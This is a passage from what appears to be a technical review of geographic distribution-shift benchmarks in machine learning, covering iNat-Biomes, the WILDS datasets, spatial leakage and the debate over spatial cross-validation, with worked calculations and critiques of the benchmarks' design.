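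| Montane grasslands | 1,279 (0.3%) | 3,430 (15.7%) | 0.4 |
| Tundra | 762 (0.2%) | 151 (0.7%) | 5.0 |
| Mediterranean forests and scrub | 70,319 (17.4%) | 2,786 (12.8%) | 25.2 |
| Deserts | 29,631 (7.3%) | 1,790 (8.2%) | 16.6 |
| Mangroves | 2,437 (0.6%) | 149 (0.7%) | 16.4 |
| Total | 404,627 | 21,784 | 18.6 |

Every biome occurs in the training data, even tundra with its 762 images, so iNat-Biomes tests a subpopulation shift.

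The proportions of the regions in FMoW-WILDS change because newer images come from different places, while the proportions of the biomes in iNat-Biomes appear to change because the test set has the same number of images for every species. Suppose a dataset has just two species, a poppy with 900 training images from the Mediterranean biome and a frog with 100 from tropical moist forest. The Mediterranean biome then has 90% of the training images but, with three test images per species, only 50% of the test images, even though the species' locations and the volunteers' habits are the same.

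The general case works the same way. Let n_s be the number of training images of species s, f_s(b) the fraction of that species' images that come from biome b, and S the number of species. If the test images of each species are a random sample of its photographs, the expected shares of biome b are

q_train(b) = Σ_s n_s · f_s(b) / Σ_s n_s

q_test(b) = Σ_s f_s(b) / S

Dividing the second by the first gives

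q_test(b) / q_train(b) = n̄ / n̄_b

Here n̄ is the average number of training images per species in the whole dataset, and n̄_b is the average for species in biome b, with each species weighted by the fraction of its images in that biome. A biome has a larger share of the test set than of the training set if its species have fewer training images than average. Tropical moist forest rises from 3.3% of the training set to 7.0% of the test set, so its species have on average less than half as many training images as species overall. The Mediterranean biome's share falls because its species have more training images than average.

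The underlying change is therefore a label shift, from long-tailed species frequencies in training to equal ones at test time. It affects even biomes whose share of the data stays the same. Temperate broadleaf forests make up 31% of both the training and test sets, but rare species make up a much larger share of the forest images at test time. Because the mix of species within each biome also changes, iNat-Biomes only loosely fits the model of subpopulation shift in which only the proportions of fixed domains change.

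This can have a large effect on accuracy even when the training and test images come from the same places. When Sierra and colleagues split their plant photographs at random, their classifier named 70.6% of the test images correctly, but its average accuracy per species was only 40.5%. The gap comes from rare species, which barely affect overall accuracy but count as much as common ones in the per-species average. Their data may be more unbalanced than iNat-Biomes, so iNat-Biomes may not show the same 30-point gap. Still, a low score on iNat-Biomes could easily be due more to rare species than to unfamiliar biomes.

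A label shift of this kind has a simple correction. If P(x|y) stays the same and all species are equally common in the test set, then

P_test(y|x) ∝ P_train(y|x) / P_train(y)

The correction divides the model's score for each species by that species' share of the training images, then rescales the results to add up to one. It needs no coordinates or biome labels. The baselines that Crasto and Rolf describe include ordinary training and several methods for handling different domains, but not this correction. Adding it would help show how much of a method's gain on iNat-Biomes is related to geography.

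### Two test counts that look swapped

Two biomes in the table have unusual ratios of training to test images. Temperate grasslands have 81,881 training images and only 137 test images, or 598 training images for each test image. Montane grasslands have 1,279 training images and 3,430 test images, a ratio of 0.4. In the other twelve biomes, the ratio is between 5 and 31.

If each species has three test images, the counts are very hard to believe. Multiplying the last column by three gives an estimate of n̄_b, the average number of training images per species in a biome. This estimate is about 1,800 for temperate grasslands and 1.1 for montane grasslands, while the dataset as a whole averages 50.

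Swapping the two test counts removes both anomalies. Temperate grasslands would then have 23.9 training images per test image and montane grasslands 9.3, well within the range of the other biomes. Swapping the two training counts would also give normal ratios, but it would make montane grasslands one of the most photographed biomes in the world. That seems unlikely because montane grasslands are places like the high Andes and the Tibetan Plateau, while temperate grasslands include the populous prairies of the United States. The error is therefore probably in the test counts, though this is inferred from the numbers alone. Counting the test images by biome would check it.

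Swapping the two test counts changes how large the shift between training and test appears. A common measure of this shift is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. It equals the smallest fraction of the training images that would have to change biome for the two sets to match. For iNat-Biomes, the distance is 24.4% with the counts as given and 9.3% with them swapped. For FMoW-WILDS, the region counts give 19.6%, so the shift in proportions in iNat-Biomes is larger than in FMoW-WILDS with the counts as given, but less than half as large with them swapped.

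If the mistake is only in the table, it doesn't affect any model's score. If the two group names are also swapped in the data, worst-group accuracy stays the same for a model that receives only the image, or the image and its coordinates. But a model that also receives the biome label would get the wrong label for 3,567 test images, or 16% of the total. That could make biome labels look less useful than they are, so it is worth checking the data for this mistake before comparing labels with coordinates.

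### The same images for validation and testing

The validation and test sets of iNat-Biomes are identical, as in the TorchSpatial version. Crasto and Rolf trained each model for 50 passes through the training data and kept the version with the highest validation accuracy. They chose and scored that version on the same images, so the final scores will be slightly too high. FMoW-WILDS avoids this because its validation and test images come from different locations and years.

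This bias is probably small. Crasto and Rolf report an average accuracy of 58.8% for ERM. On 21,784 images, an accuracy of 58.8% has a standard error of about 0.33 points. If all 50 versions of a model were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would score about 2.25 standard errors, or 0.75 points, above its true accuracy. In practice, versions of the same model make mostly the same mistakes, so the bias should be well below 0.75 points.

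Crasto and Rolf raised worst-biome accuracy by 15 points or more by feeding coordinates into the model alongside the image features. A bias of under a point can't explain a gain that large, but it could matter when comparing similar methods that differ by half a point. Small biomes add more uncertainty because each image counts for more. Flooded grassland has 69 images, so each one accounts for 1.4 points of that biome's accuracy.

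A more serious limitation is that iNat-Biomes has no in-distribution test set like the one that revealed the performance drop for Africa on FMoW-WILDS. The worst biome can only be compared with the average, which does not control for differences in difficulty between biomes.

Holding out some training images would help with both problems. Researchers could use one random sample, instead of the test images, to choose between versions of a model. Another, with the original long-tailed mix of species, could serve as the in-distribution test set.

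### Species ranges as a clue to the label

Most species live only in certain parts of the world, unlike hospitals or road bridges, which can be almost anywhere. For example, the Carolina chickadee and the black-capped chickadee are small North American birds that are hard to tell apart in a photograph. The Carolina chickadee lives in the southeastern United States and the black-capped chickadee lives further north, and their ranges overlap only in a narrow band. A chickadee photographed in Florida is therefore almost certainly a Carolina chickadee.

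Bayes' rule describes how to combine the two kinds of evidence. Let ℓ be the location, and suppose that for a given species, the appearance of the photograph does not depend on where someone took it. Then

P(y|x, ℓ) ∝ P(y|x) · P(y|ℓ) / P(y)

Suppose an image classifier gives species A a probability of 55% and species B 45%. The two are equally common overall, but at this location nine out of ten sightings are of B. Multiplying each probability by the species' share of local sightings gives 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.055 for A and 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405 for B, so the probability of B rises to 88% and B replaces A as the top prediction.

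Geo Priors, one of the methods Crasto and Rolf tested, combines image-based and location-based predictions in roughly this way. Dividing by P(y) matters when species differ greatly in frequency. Both predictions are already weighted towards common species, so multiplying them without dividing counts that weighting twice.

iNaturalist also uses location in practice. It weights its automatic species suggestions by where each species is likely to occur. Replacing a coarse one-degree grid with a learned model of species ranges improved the accuracy of its top suggestion by about 4%.

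Coordinates help on iNat-Biomes because the training images cover the same biomes as the test images and, presumably, often the same areas. A model can learn from Californian photographs which species people see in California. If the training data included no photographs from Chile, the model would have no sightings to show which species live there, and the coordinates could even mislead it.

The species ranges that a model learns, P(y|ℓ), reflect which species volunteers photograph at a location, which is not quite the same as which species live there. The difference doesn't lower the score as long as the test images come from the same volunteers. It would matter for images from an automatic camera in a remote forest, which records whatever passes in front of it.

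### Volunteer bias and DivShift

Sierra and colleagues describe how volunteer photographs differ from a systematic survey. Volunteers favour green spaces that are easy to reach, and go out more at weekends and in good weather. Large, attractive or exotic species get more attention. A few dedicated users record more species, in more kinds of habitat, than everyone else. Whiter and wealthier areas have more observations. In the paper's data, California has 6.22 observations per square kilometre and Alaska has 0.01.

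To measure how much these biases matter, Sierra and colleagues collected about 7.3 million iNaturalist images of 7,607 plant species (their abstract rounds this to almost 7.5 million). The images come from 11 states, provinces and territories between Alaska and the Mexican state of Baja California Sur. Sierra and colleagues divided them in five ways, each of which stands for one kind of bias:

- by human impact, with wilderness on one side and heavily modified land on the other;
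- by date, with the City Nature Challenge, an annual recording event in late April, against the rest of the year;
- by observer, with people who have under 50 research-grade observations against those with over 1,000;
- by state or province;
- by the treatment of common species, with all their images kept or at most 300 of each.

For the first four, they trained a small image network, ResNet-18, on one part and tested it on held-out images from that part and on images from another. A model trained only on California has no training images from British Columbia, so this is domain generalisation, unlike the test in iNat-Biomes.

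They also measured how much the species frequencies differ between the two parts, with the Jensen-Shannon distance. For two sets of frequencies P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, it is

d(P, Q) = √[½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)]

where the sums run over the species. The distance is 0 when the frequencies are identical and 1 when the two sets have no species in common. Because random sampling alone produces some distance, Sierra and colleagues subtracted the distance between the training and test images of the same part. They used only the species that occur in both parts. The table gives the result, multiplied by 100, and the change in accuracy from familiar to unfamiliar test images.

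| Trained on | Tested on | Distance in species frequencies | Change in accuracy per image | Change in accuracy per species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilderness | Modified land | 49.3 | −35.3 | −15.4 |
| Modified land | Wilderness | 71.9 | −11.3 | +6.9 |
| City Nature Challenge | Rest of the year | 19.5 | −17.9 | −10.0 |
| Rest of the year | City Nature Challenge | 36.4 | +1.9 | +9.2 |
| Casual observers | Engaged observers | 26.7 | −23.1 | −12.5 |
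| Engaged observers | Casual observers | 33.2 | +4.9 | +3.8 |
| California | British Columbia | 79.0 | −29.1 | −15.2 |
| California | Baja California | 59.7 | −10.3 | +5.9 |
| California | Baja California Sur | 87.5 | −39.9 | −10.1 |
| British Columbia | Washington | 28.4 | −8.9 | −5.4 |
| British Columbia | Yukon | 75.6 | −32.4 | −10.8 |

In every case the drop in accuracy is a smaller number than the distance, and Sierra and colleagues conclude that the biases harm performance less than the difference in species frequencies would suggest. This comparison is hard to justify, because there is no reason to expect a distance of 49 on a scale from 0 to 100 to produce a drop of 49 percentage points. The two numbers are also close in some cases. For the City Nature Challenge, the distance is 19.5 and the drop is 17.9, and it is equally standard to omit the square root from the distance formula,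 which could make the distance smaller than the drop.

Between states, a larger distance goes with a larger drop. For the model trained on California, the correlation between the two is about 0.8 across the eight places where Sierra and colleagues tested it. For the British Columbia model, it is about 0.9 across five places. For the six comparisons by human impact, date and observer, it is close to zero. These figures are rough because there are so few points, but they suggest that differences in species frequencies explain losses between states much better than losses between kinds of volunteer data.

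The amount of training data probably accounts for much of the rest. Wilderness makes up about 48% of the land in the study area but 2% of the images. (The paper's text gives its share of images as about 6%, but the paper's counts give 2%.) Modified land has about 50 times as many research-grade images. Averaged over ecoregions, the model trained on modified land scored 59.5% on wilderness images, higher than the 52.8% scored by the model trained on wilderness.

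The exception was species that volunteers photograph mostly in wilderness, for which the wilderness model did better on wilderness images. Sierra and colleagues take this as a reason to collect more images in wilderness, since those plants or their surroundings seem to have features that images from modified land don't show.

The model trained on engaged observers' photographs did better even on casual observers' photographs, with 70.6% against 63.8% averaged over ecoregions. Sierra and colleagues attribute this gap to picture quality, because the two training sets are closer in size than those in their other comparisons. But the engaged observers still supplied 3.5 times as many research-grade images, and more species. Each model also trained for ten passes through its data, so the model with the larger set received 3.5 times as many updates. Repeating the test with equal numbers of images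 per species would show whether quality matters by itself. Without that test, their advice to consider discarding photographs from people with fewer than 50 observations seems premature.

A larger network lost almost as much accuracy as the small one when trained on casual observers' images and tested on engaged observers' images. The small ResNet lost 23.1 percentage points, the larger ResNet lost 22.7, and a vision transformer, a more modern design, lost 23.1. The transformer was more accurate on both sets of images, scoring 79.0% on the casual observers' images, compared with 71.1% for the larger ResNet.

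The experiment with common species is the closest to iNat-Biomes, but it rebalances the training set and leaves the test set long-tailed. Limiting common species to 300 images each reduced the training data from 4.7 to 2.0 million images. Average accuracy fell from 70.9% to 55.0% on the most frequent species and rose from 24.7% to 26.6% on rare species. Accuracy averaged over ecoregions fell from 72.0% to 51.3%. The limit might look better on a test set with equal numbers of images per species, where the small gains on rarer species would count for more. The best training mix therefore depends on whether the user wants to recognise common invasive plants or rare endangered ones.

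Sierra and colleagues also compared a random split with a split by location, which assigned whole squares of 50 by 50 kilometres to either training or test. Accuracy was 70.6% with the random split and 66.3% with the location split. Testing on new squares within a well-covered region is evidently much easier than testing on a new state.

Sierra and colleagues assigned images to training and test one by one. An observation has almost two images on average, so one picture of a plant can end up in training and another in test. This makes the familiar test images too easy and the drops in the table too large. It also makes the wilderness result more convincing, because the wilderness model still scored lower on its own images, where the overlap helped it.

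Second, they tested each model only on species in its training data. A plant that grows in Baja California Sur but not in California is left out of the California model's test, even though the model would certainly get it wrong. This may also explain why that model's average accuracy per species rose by 5.9 points in Baja California, since the remaining species were all in its training data. iNat-Biomes has the same restriction, with all 8,142 species included as possible answers from the start, so neither dataset measures how often a model will be given a species it wasn't trained on.

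## Splitting by country, camera or distance

FMoW-WILDS and iNat-Biomes include training images from every region or biome they test on. Other benchmarks leave whole countries, fields or cameras out of the training data, so they test domain generalisation across places. The choice of boundary strongly affects the score because it determines how geographically close and how similar the nearest training example can be to a test image.

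### New countries: PovertyMap-WILDS

In PovertyMap-WILDS, a model estimates the wealth of African villages from satellite images. These figures usually come from household surveys, which are expensive. According to Koh and colleagues, at least four years pass between national wealth surveys in most African countries, and some have gone more than a decade without one. A model that worked in countries with no recent survey would be useful to aid organisations.

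The dataset covers 19,669 villages in 23 countries, surveyed from 2009 to 2016. Each image has seven channels from the Landsat satellites and an eighth for the brightness of lights at night. Images are 224 pixels wide at 30 metres per pixel, so each shows an area about 6.7 km across. The label is an index of household assets, calculated as the weighted sum of survey answers that captures the most variation between households.

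Koh and colleagues divided the countries at random in five ways, or folds. In each fold, the training set has about 10,000 images from 13 or 14 countries. Four or five other countries supply the OOD validation set, and another four or five supply the OOD test set, with about 4,000 images in each set. Two smaller ID sets of about 1,000 images each come from the training countries. Averaging over the five folds makes the result less dependent on which countries are in the test set.

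The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted wealth ŷ and surveyed wealth y:

r = cov(ŷ, y) / (σ_ŷ · σ_y)

The correlation r is 1 for a perfect positive linear relation and 0 for no linear relation. Adding the same amount to every prediction doesn't change r, so a model that rates all the test villages as much too poor can still get a high score. That error is acceptable for ranking villages by need, but not for estimating how many people live below a fixed poverty line.

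Koh and colleagues also calculate r separately for urban and rural areas and use the lower value as the main score. They train a small network, ResNet-18, with ERM.

| | Training countries | New countries | New countries, after training on all countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All villages | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Urban | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Rural | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Worse of urban and rural | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

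The overall correlation falls by only 0.04, while the worse of the two groups falls by 0.12. A simple calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose a share f of the variation in wealth is the difference between the urban and rural averages, and the model gets this difference right. Within each group its predictions have a correlation of ρ with the truth and are as spread out as the true values. Then

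r_overall = f + (1 − f) · ρ

In the training countries, the urban and rural correlations average 0.615, and an f of 0.53 gives the observed overall correlation of 0.82. In the new countries they average 0.525, and the same f gives 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.525 ≈ 0.78, which also matches the observed figure. These results are consistent with a model that still distinguishes towns from countryside in new countries but is worse at ranking villages within each group. The overall correlation falls by only 0.04, while the average of the urban and rural correlations falls by 0.09.

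The last column of the table shows a mixed-to-test comparison, in which Koh and colleagues drew the training images evenly from all 23 countries, taking fewer from each. The rural correlation in the test countries rose from 0.46 to 0.60, close to the 0.61 that the retrained model reached in the original training countries. The test countries are evidently no harder than the others, as expected when countries are assigned to sets at random.

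The survey organisation blurs the coordinates to protect privacy, by up to 2 km in towns and up to 10 km in rural areas. An image extends only 3.4 km from its centre to each side and 4.8 km to each corner, so some rural images may not show the surveyed village. This may help explain why rural correlations are lower everywhere, but not why they fall in new countries, since the blurring affects both sets.

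A new country can also be close to the training countries. Koh and colleagues assign countries at random and more than half are in the training set, so most test countries probably border a training country. A village just across the border may share its climate, crops and building styles with villages in the training set.

### New cameras and new wheat fields

WILDS splits its iWildCam dataset much more finely, by individual camera. The dataset contains 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a burst of pictures when an animal sets off a sensor. The model assigns each photograph one of 182 labels, including "empty", which applies to about a third of the images.

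Koh and colleagues randomly assigned 243 cameras to training, 32 to OOD validation and 48 to the OOD test set. They also made an ID test set of pictures that the training cameras took on days not used for training. They kept each burst of pictures in the same split because consecutive pictures of the same animal are almost identical.

The main score is macro F1, the average of each species' F1 score, so rare species count as much as common ones. The ERM model scored 47.0 on familiar cameras and 31.0 on new ones. Its ordinary accuracy dropped much less, from 75.7% to 71.6%. The drop in performance is therefore mostly on rare species, which are often the ones conservationists most want to find.

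Koh and colleagues suspect that the model learns to associate certain species with certain places. A fixed camera has the same background in every picture. If one camera photographs a lot of impala, the model can learn to predict "impala" from the clearing in front of it. That works for pictures the same camera takes on other days, but fails at other cameras.

Koh and colleagues used only a train-to-train comparison here, but the validation results suggest that even randomly divided sets of cameras can differ in difficulty. Accuracy was 62.7% on the 32 new validation cameras and 71.6% on the 48 new test cameras, while macro F1 was higher on the validation cameras, at 37.4. Both sets are random samples of new cameras, so these differences come largely from which cameras and species each set includes. A few busy cameras can also dominate a set, because each camera contributes between 1 and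 8,494 pictures, with a median of 194. The 16-point drop in macro F1 is large enough that it is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain. Koh and colleagues recommend checking it with a mixed-to-test comparison.

The random split also allows a new camera to be in the same reserve as a training camera. iWildCam tests whether a model works with a new view and background much more than whether it works in a new part of the world.

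Koh and colleagues split GlobalWheat, the wheat dataset in WILDS, by continent. Its 6,515 images come from 47 recording sessions in 12 countries. The training set has 18 European sessions, 13 of them French, and the test set has 11 sessions from Australia and 10 from North America. The task is to draw a box around every head of wheat. Accuracy for an image is the number of correct boxes divided by the sum of correct boxes, missed heads and false detections. Koh and colleagues average this within each session and then across sessions, so that large sessions don't dominate.

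Accuracy was 77.1% on other images from the European sessions and 51.2% on the test sessions, a drop of 25.9 points. The mixed-to-test comparison gives a gap about half as large, 63.3% against 49.6%. (The 49.6% differs from the 51.2% because it uses only half of the test images.) In PovertyMap-WILDS, the two comparisons give similar gaps for the worse group, 0.12 and 0.15. This is probably because random sets of African countries are about equally difficult, while European wheat fields are easier than those in the GlobalWheat test set.

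The results by session, averaged here for each location, show how much one new place can differ from another:

| Test location | Sessions | Trained on Europe only | With local images in training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saskatoon, Canada | 1 | 77.1% | 78.3% | 1.2 |
| Australia | 11 | 50.6% | 61.2% | 10.6 |
| Ciudad Obregón, Mexico | 3 | 56.5% | 68.3% | 11.8 |
| Manhattan, Kansas | 4 | 50.9% | 72.2% | 21.3 |
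| Maricopa, Arizona | 2 | 17.0% | 41.8% | 24.8 |

In Saskatoon, the European model did as well as it did at home, even though the images came from a tractor-mounted sensor, which no training session had used. In Kansas, also with a tractor, it lost about 21 points that local training images could have recovered. The Arizona images have harsh contrast and many heads hidden under leaves, and the model struggled with them even after training on half of them. Results in an unseen country can therefore range from no loss to near-total failure, and the average depends heavily on which fields are in the test set.

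Another problem with the 63.3% is that Koh and colleagues split each test session in half at random and used one half for training, so the retrained model had seen the same field on the same day, with the same sensor. The figure measures how well a detector does with labels from the exact field it will work in, which is an easier condition than having labels from another farm in the same country.

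### Spatial autocorrelation and leakage

The wheat example is a case of a more general problem. Places near each other tend to be alike, a tendency known as spatial autocorrelation. Researchers often describe it with a variogram, which plots half the average squared difference between pairs of places against the distance h between them:

γ(h) = ½ · average of [z(s) − z(s′)]² over pairs of places s and s′ at distance h

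Here z is the quantity of interest, such as wealth. The curve usually rises with distance and then levels off at a distance called the range. Two places farther apart than the range are no more alike than any random pair.

Autocorrelation can inflate a test score through leakage, where information about the test answers gets into the training data. This could happen in PovertyMap-WILDS.

1. Nearby villages have similar wealth. Koh and colleagues plot the difference in wealth between pairs of villages against distance, and it is smallest for close neighbours.
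2. Nearby villages also look alike from space. If they are less than about 6.7 km apart, their images can even show some of the same ground.
3. Koh and colleagues divide the images from the training countries at random, about 10,000 for training and 2,000 for ID validation and testing. The nearest labelled neighbour of a test village is therefore in the training set about five times out of six, and at least one of its two nearest neighbours is there 97% of the time.
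4. The model can then do well by recognising the area and repeating the neighbour's wealth, without having learned which features of a village indicate wealth.
5. In a new country there are no such neighbours, except near a border, and this strategy stops working.

Suppose, for illustration, that the correlation in wealth between two places h kilometres apart is e^(−h/50). A "model" that only copies the label of the nearest training village would have a correlation of 0.90 with the truth if that village were 5 km away, 0.37 at 50 km and 0.05 at 150 km. In a densely surveyed area, it would score very well on a random split without using satellite images at all.

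Yeh and colleagues, who assembled the original poverty data, ensured that images in different ID sets never overlapped. They also found a much smaller drop in new countries than Koh and colleagues, who attribute the difference to how the two teams split the data and accept that their own model may benefit from memorising places. Koh and colleagues consider this reasonable, because as surveys cover more of a country, memorising becomes a better way to fill in the rest. That is a fair defence of the ID score as an estimate for unsurveyed villages in well-surveyed countries. But the drop from 0.57 to 0.45 combines two effects, the move to a different country and the loss of close neighbours. The mixed-to-test result has the same ambiguity, since sampling from all countries also gives the test villages neighbours in the training set. Repeating both comparisons with, say, a 20 km gap between training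 and test villages would separate the two effects.

The best-known demonstration of leakage is *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, by Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020). They used inventories of 11.8 million trees in five central African countries to calculate biomass, the mass of living trees per hectare, for about 60,000 one-kilometre squares. They then trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict biomass from satellite, climate and terrain data. Biomass was correlated between squares up to about 120 km apart, and the predictors were correlated over even longer distances.

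The model explained 53% of the variation in biomass when tested on randomly chosen squares. A second test used one square at a time and removed all training squares within a certain radius of it. The model explained 50% of the variation with a radius of zero, about 15% with a radius of 50 km, and practically none beyond 100 km.

A second random forest, given only each square's coordinates, did about as well as the first at every distance. Ploton and colleagues also predicted each square's coordinates from the satellite and environmental data, with a typical error of only 25 km. The climate and terrain at a location are apparently distinctive enough to identify it, so the first model could use them to locate a square roughly and draw on the biomass of its neighbours. The usual check for this problem, looking for spatial patterns in the model's errors, did not detect it because the model's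 predictions already reproduced the spatial pattern.

### The dispute over spatial cross-validation

Cross-validation divides the data into parts, called folds, and tests a model on each fold in turn after training it on the others. Ordinary cross-validation assigns examples to folds at random. Spatial cross-validation separates training and test data geographically, in one of two ways. Block methods divide the map into areas and use each as a test set in turn. Buffer methods test on one point at a time and exclude all points within a fixed radius of it from training.

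Ploton and colleagues used both methods. For the block method, they grouped their squares into 44 clusters, each up to 150 km across. The share of variation the model explained fell from 53% under ordinary cross-validation to 14%, and the typical error rose from 56.5 to 77.5 tonnes per hectare. That is barely better than predicting the training average everywhere, which would have given an error of 82. They concluded that ordinary cross-validation is invalid for spatial data, because a test point near a training point is not an independent check.

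Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, rejected this conclusion, along with similar arguments in earlier work, including a 2017 paper by Roberts and colleagues. They start from what map accuracy means. A map of N squares has a true typical error,

RMSE = √[(1/N) Σ_i (ẑ_i − z_i)²]

where ẑ_i is the predicted value for square i, z_i is the true value, and the sum runs over every square on the map, including those close to training points. To estimate it, one needs a probability sample, in which every square has a known, non-zero chance of selection. A simple random sample is the easiest kind. The average error over such a sample is a fair estimate of the error over the map, however strongly neighbouring squares resemble each other. If some test squares are close to training points, that is because some of the map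 is too. Leaving them out gives an estimate for only the hardest parts of the map.

They tested this on a 928 by 1,642 km area of the Amazon, treating an existing biomass map as the truth, which let them calculate the error over the whole area. They drew 500 training samples of 500 squares under each of three sampling schemes and compared the estimated errors with the true error. Estimates from a separate random test sample were correct on average under all three schemes. Ordinary cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the training squares were spread evenly or at random, but underestimated the error when they were clustered. Both spatial methods overestimated the error under all three schemes, the buffer method severely.

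The buffer in this experiment had a radius of 350 km, so a circle around a central point covers about a quarter of the study area. Removing it takes away all the nearby points but also roughly a quarter of the training data, and having less data will itself make the model worse. A smaller buffer would presumably have been less pessimistic, but Wadoux and colleagues point out that its size is difficult to choose. *LiDAR-based reference aboveground biomass maps for tropical forests*, which also covers central Africa, uses a buffer of only 100 metres, partly because the researchers expected little autocorrelation at the much finer resolution of their maps.

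The two sides are to some extent measuring different things. Let E(h) be the average squared error at a distance h from the nearest training point, and p(h) the share of the places of interest at that distance. The overall squared error is then

E_total = Σ_h p(h) · E(h)

Ordinary cross-validation tests a model at the distances between training points, which are short when the data are clustered. Spatial cross-validation tests it only at distances beyond the block or buffer. In both cases, these distances may differ from those between the training points and the places where people will use the model.

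Suppose, using the figures from central Africa, that the typical error is 56.5 tonnes per hectare near the inventories and 82 far from them, and that 60% of the mapped forest is near. The error for the whole map is then √(0.6 × 56.5² + 0.4 × 82²) ≈ 68, well above the ordinary estimate and well below the error for remote forest. The 60% is invented, but Ploton and colleagues make a similar calculation when they convert each square's distance from the nearest inventory into an expected accuracy.

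Wadoux and colleagues are right that spatial cross-validation can badly misestimate a map's average accuracy, as their experiment shows. But their results also show that ordinary cross-validation is too optimistic when samples form dense clusters with large gaps between them, as the forest inventories in central Africa do. The finding that the model had learned almost nothing that applied beyond 100 km also still holds, and a single accuracy figure for the whole map would not have shown it.

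According to Nowosad and Meyer (2026), researchers agree that an independent probability sample is ideal but disagree about what to do when there isn't one, as is often the case.

The right split for a benchmark depends on the intended use. If an agency wants to estimate wealth in villages between those it has surveyed, a random split is a reasonable test, as long as the surveyed villages are spread like the others. If it wants estimates for a country with no survey, testing on whole held-out countries is right. The objection that this leaves out the easy places doesn't apply, because such a country has none. Problems arise when someone uses a score from one kind of split to judge a model for the other use.

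### Country and region splits since 2025

*CoDEx* (2025) splits fMoW, the collection behind FMoW-WILDS, by country, with each country as a domain. It compares domain-generalisation methods, which use only the training set, and domain-adaptation methods, which also use the test images but not their labels. Domain adaptation is often realistic for satellite data, because images of almost every country are available long before anyone has labelled them.

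*Multi-Modal, Multi-Temporal Geospatial Foundation Models Improve Global Above-Ground Biomass Estimation* (2026) uses three training sets for each test region (Africa, South Asia and South America). One contains only data from that region, another contains data from everywhere else, and the last contains all the data. Comparing the last two shows how much local labels add, much like a mixed-to-test comparison, but the combined set is also larger, so part of any gain could come from the extra data.

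Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli (2025), in *Analysing Satellite Imagery Classification under Spatial Domain Shift across Geographic Regions*, built a large dataset called DSGR to test classifiers on new regions. They were particularly concerned about Africa and Oceania, which have little labelled satellite data. They trained models on a single region and on several regions together. Recent domain generalisation methods all performed poorly, with little difference between them. Ordinary ERM outperformed even the latest of these methods when it started from CLIP, a network pretrained on a huge number of captioned web images.

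An unseen region is harder to define for a network like CLIP, which learned from web images. Those images include satellite pictures from all over the world, so CLIP's training data may include African towns even if the DSGR training set contains none. The same applies to geospatial foundation models, which are large networks trained on vast numbers of unlabelled satellite images and then adapted to a task. For these models, "unseen" usually means only that the task's training set had no labels from the region.

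In *EarthShift* (2026), Doerksen and Kerner tested eight geospatial foundation models on 11 tasks with five types of shift, including changes of location, time period, sensor and scale. For each task, they paired an in-distribution dataset with an out-of-distribution one. On average, the models did 15–20% worse out of distribution according to the paper's abstract, or "around 20%" according to the project's website. Size, design and training method made little difference. The geospatial models were about as robust as general image models and networks trained from scratch on labelled data. With full fine-tuning, each of the top three models came first on one or two of the five types of shift.

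Location is only one of the five types, so the 15–20% drop does not isolate the effect of moving to a new place. Some of the drop could also come from differences between the paired datasets, which contain different images and sometimes come from different sources with their own labelling habits. These differences affect the comparison between models less, because all the models are tested on the same pairs. The finding that geospatial pretraining does not make models especially robust is therefore more reliable than the estimated size of the drop.

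Hossain, Vaghasiya and colleagues (2026), in *FairRSFM*, returned to biomes, but merged the 14 into six larger groups because many datasets have too few images from some biomes to score them separately. The groups are:

- dense forests with little seasonal change;
- forests with strong seasons;
- grassland and scrub;
- cold regions with short growing seasons;
- deserts and other dry, bare land;
- wetlands and similar areas where water shapes the landscape.

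They grouped images by the coordinates of each image's centre and tested three geospatial foundation models, Prithvi-EO-2.0, SatMAE and DOFA, on four datasets, two for classifying whole images and two for labelling every pixel. They kept the pretrained networks fixed and trained only a small output layer for each task.

On m-EuroSAT, a land-cover dataset with 1,000 test images, Prithvi had a macro F1 of 90.98% overall and 83.72% in its worst group. The gap was wider on m-SA-Crop-Type, which requires mapping crops pixel by pixel. The score is the overlap between each crop's predicted and true areas divided by their combined area, averaged over crops. Prithvi scored 27.30% overall and 18.47% for dry, bare land.

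Hossain and colleagues train on images from the same groups they test, so these gaps describe uneven performance across familiar types of landscape. Some of the datasets also cover limited areas, with EuroSAT restricted to Europe and the crop dataset to South Africa. The crop dataset's "dry land" score therefore measures performance on South African farmland and is little evidence of performance in the Sahara or central Australia.

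Merging groups can also raise the worst score even if the model doesn't change. If a model gets 40% on 100 images from one biome and 70% on 300 images from another, the merged group scores 62.5%, which hides the first biome's low score. Hossain and colleagues keep the original 14 labels, so anyone with enough images can check for this. Each group's score averages only over the classes that occur in that group, so a group may score lower partly because its classes are harder to tell apart.

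The table below compares these benchmarks with FMoW-WILDS and iNat-Biomes. The scores use different measures, so they are not comparable from row to row.

| Benchmark | Boundary or grouping | Are the test places unseen? | Score with ERM, unless stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW-WILDS | Years, scored by world region | New sites and years, familiar regions | Worst-region accuracy 32.3%, or 48.6% with later images in training |
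| iNat-Biomes | 14 biomes | No, all biomes are in training | Accuracy 58.8% on average, 53.1% in the worst biome |
| PovertyMap-WILDS | Countries | Yes, but often next to training countries | Worse of urban and rural r: 0.57 in training countries, 0.45 in new ones |
| iWildCam | Individual cameras | New cameras, possibly in familiar areas | Macro F1 47.0 on training cameras, 31.0 on new ones |
| GlobalWheat | Countries, on separate continents | Yes | Accuracy 49.6%, or 63.3% with images from the test fields in training |
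| DSGR | World regions | Yes, in the labelled data | ERM with CLIP ahead of recent specialised methods |
| EarthShift | Paired datasets, five types of shift | Only for shifts of location | Foundation models 15–20% worse out of distribution |
| FairRSFM | Six groups of biomes | No, the groups are in training | Prithvi on m-EuroSAT: macro F1 90.98% overall, 83.72% in the worst group |

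## How unequal group sizes affect the worst-group score

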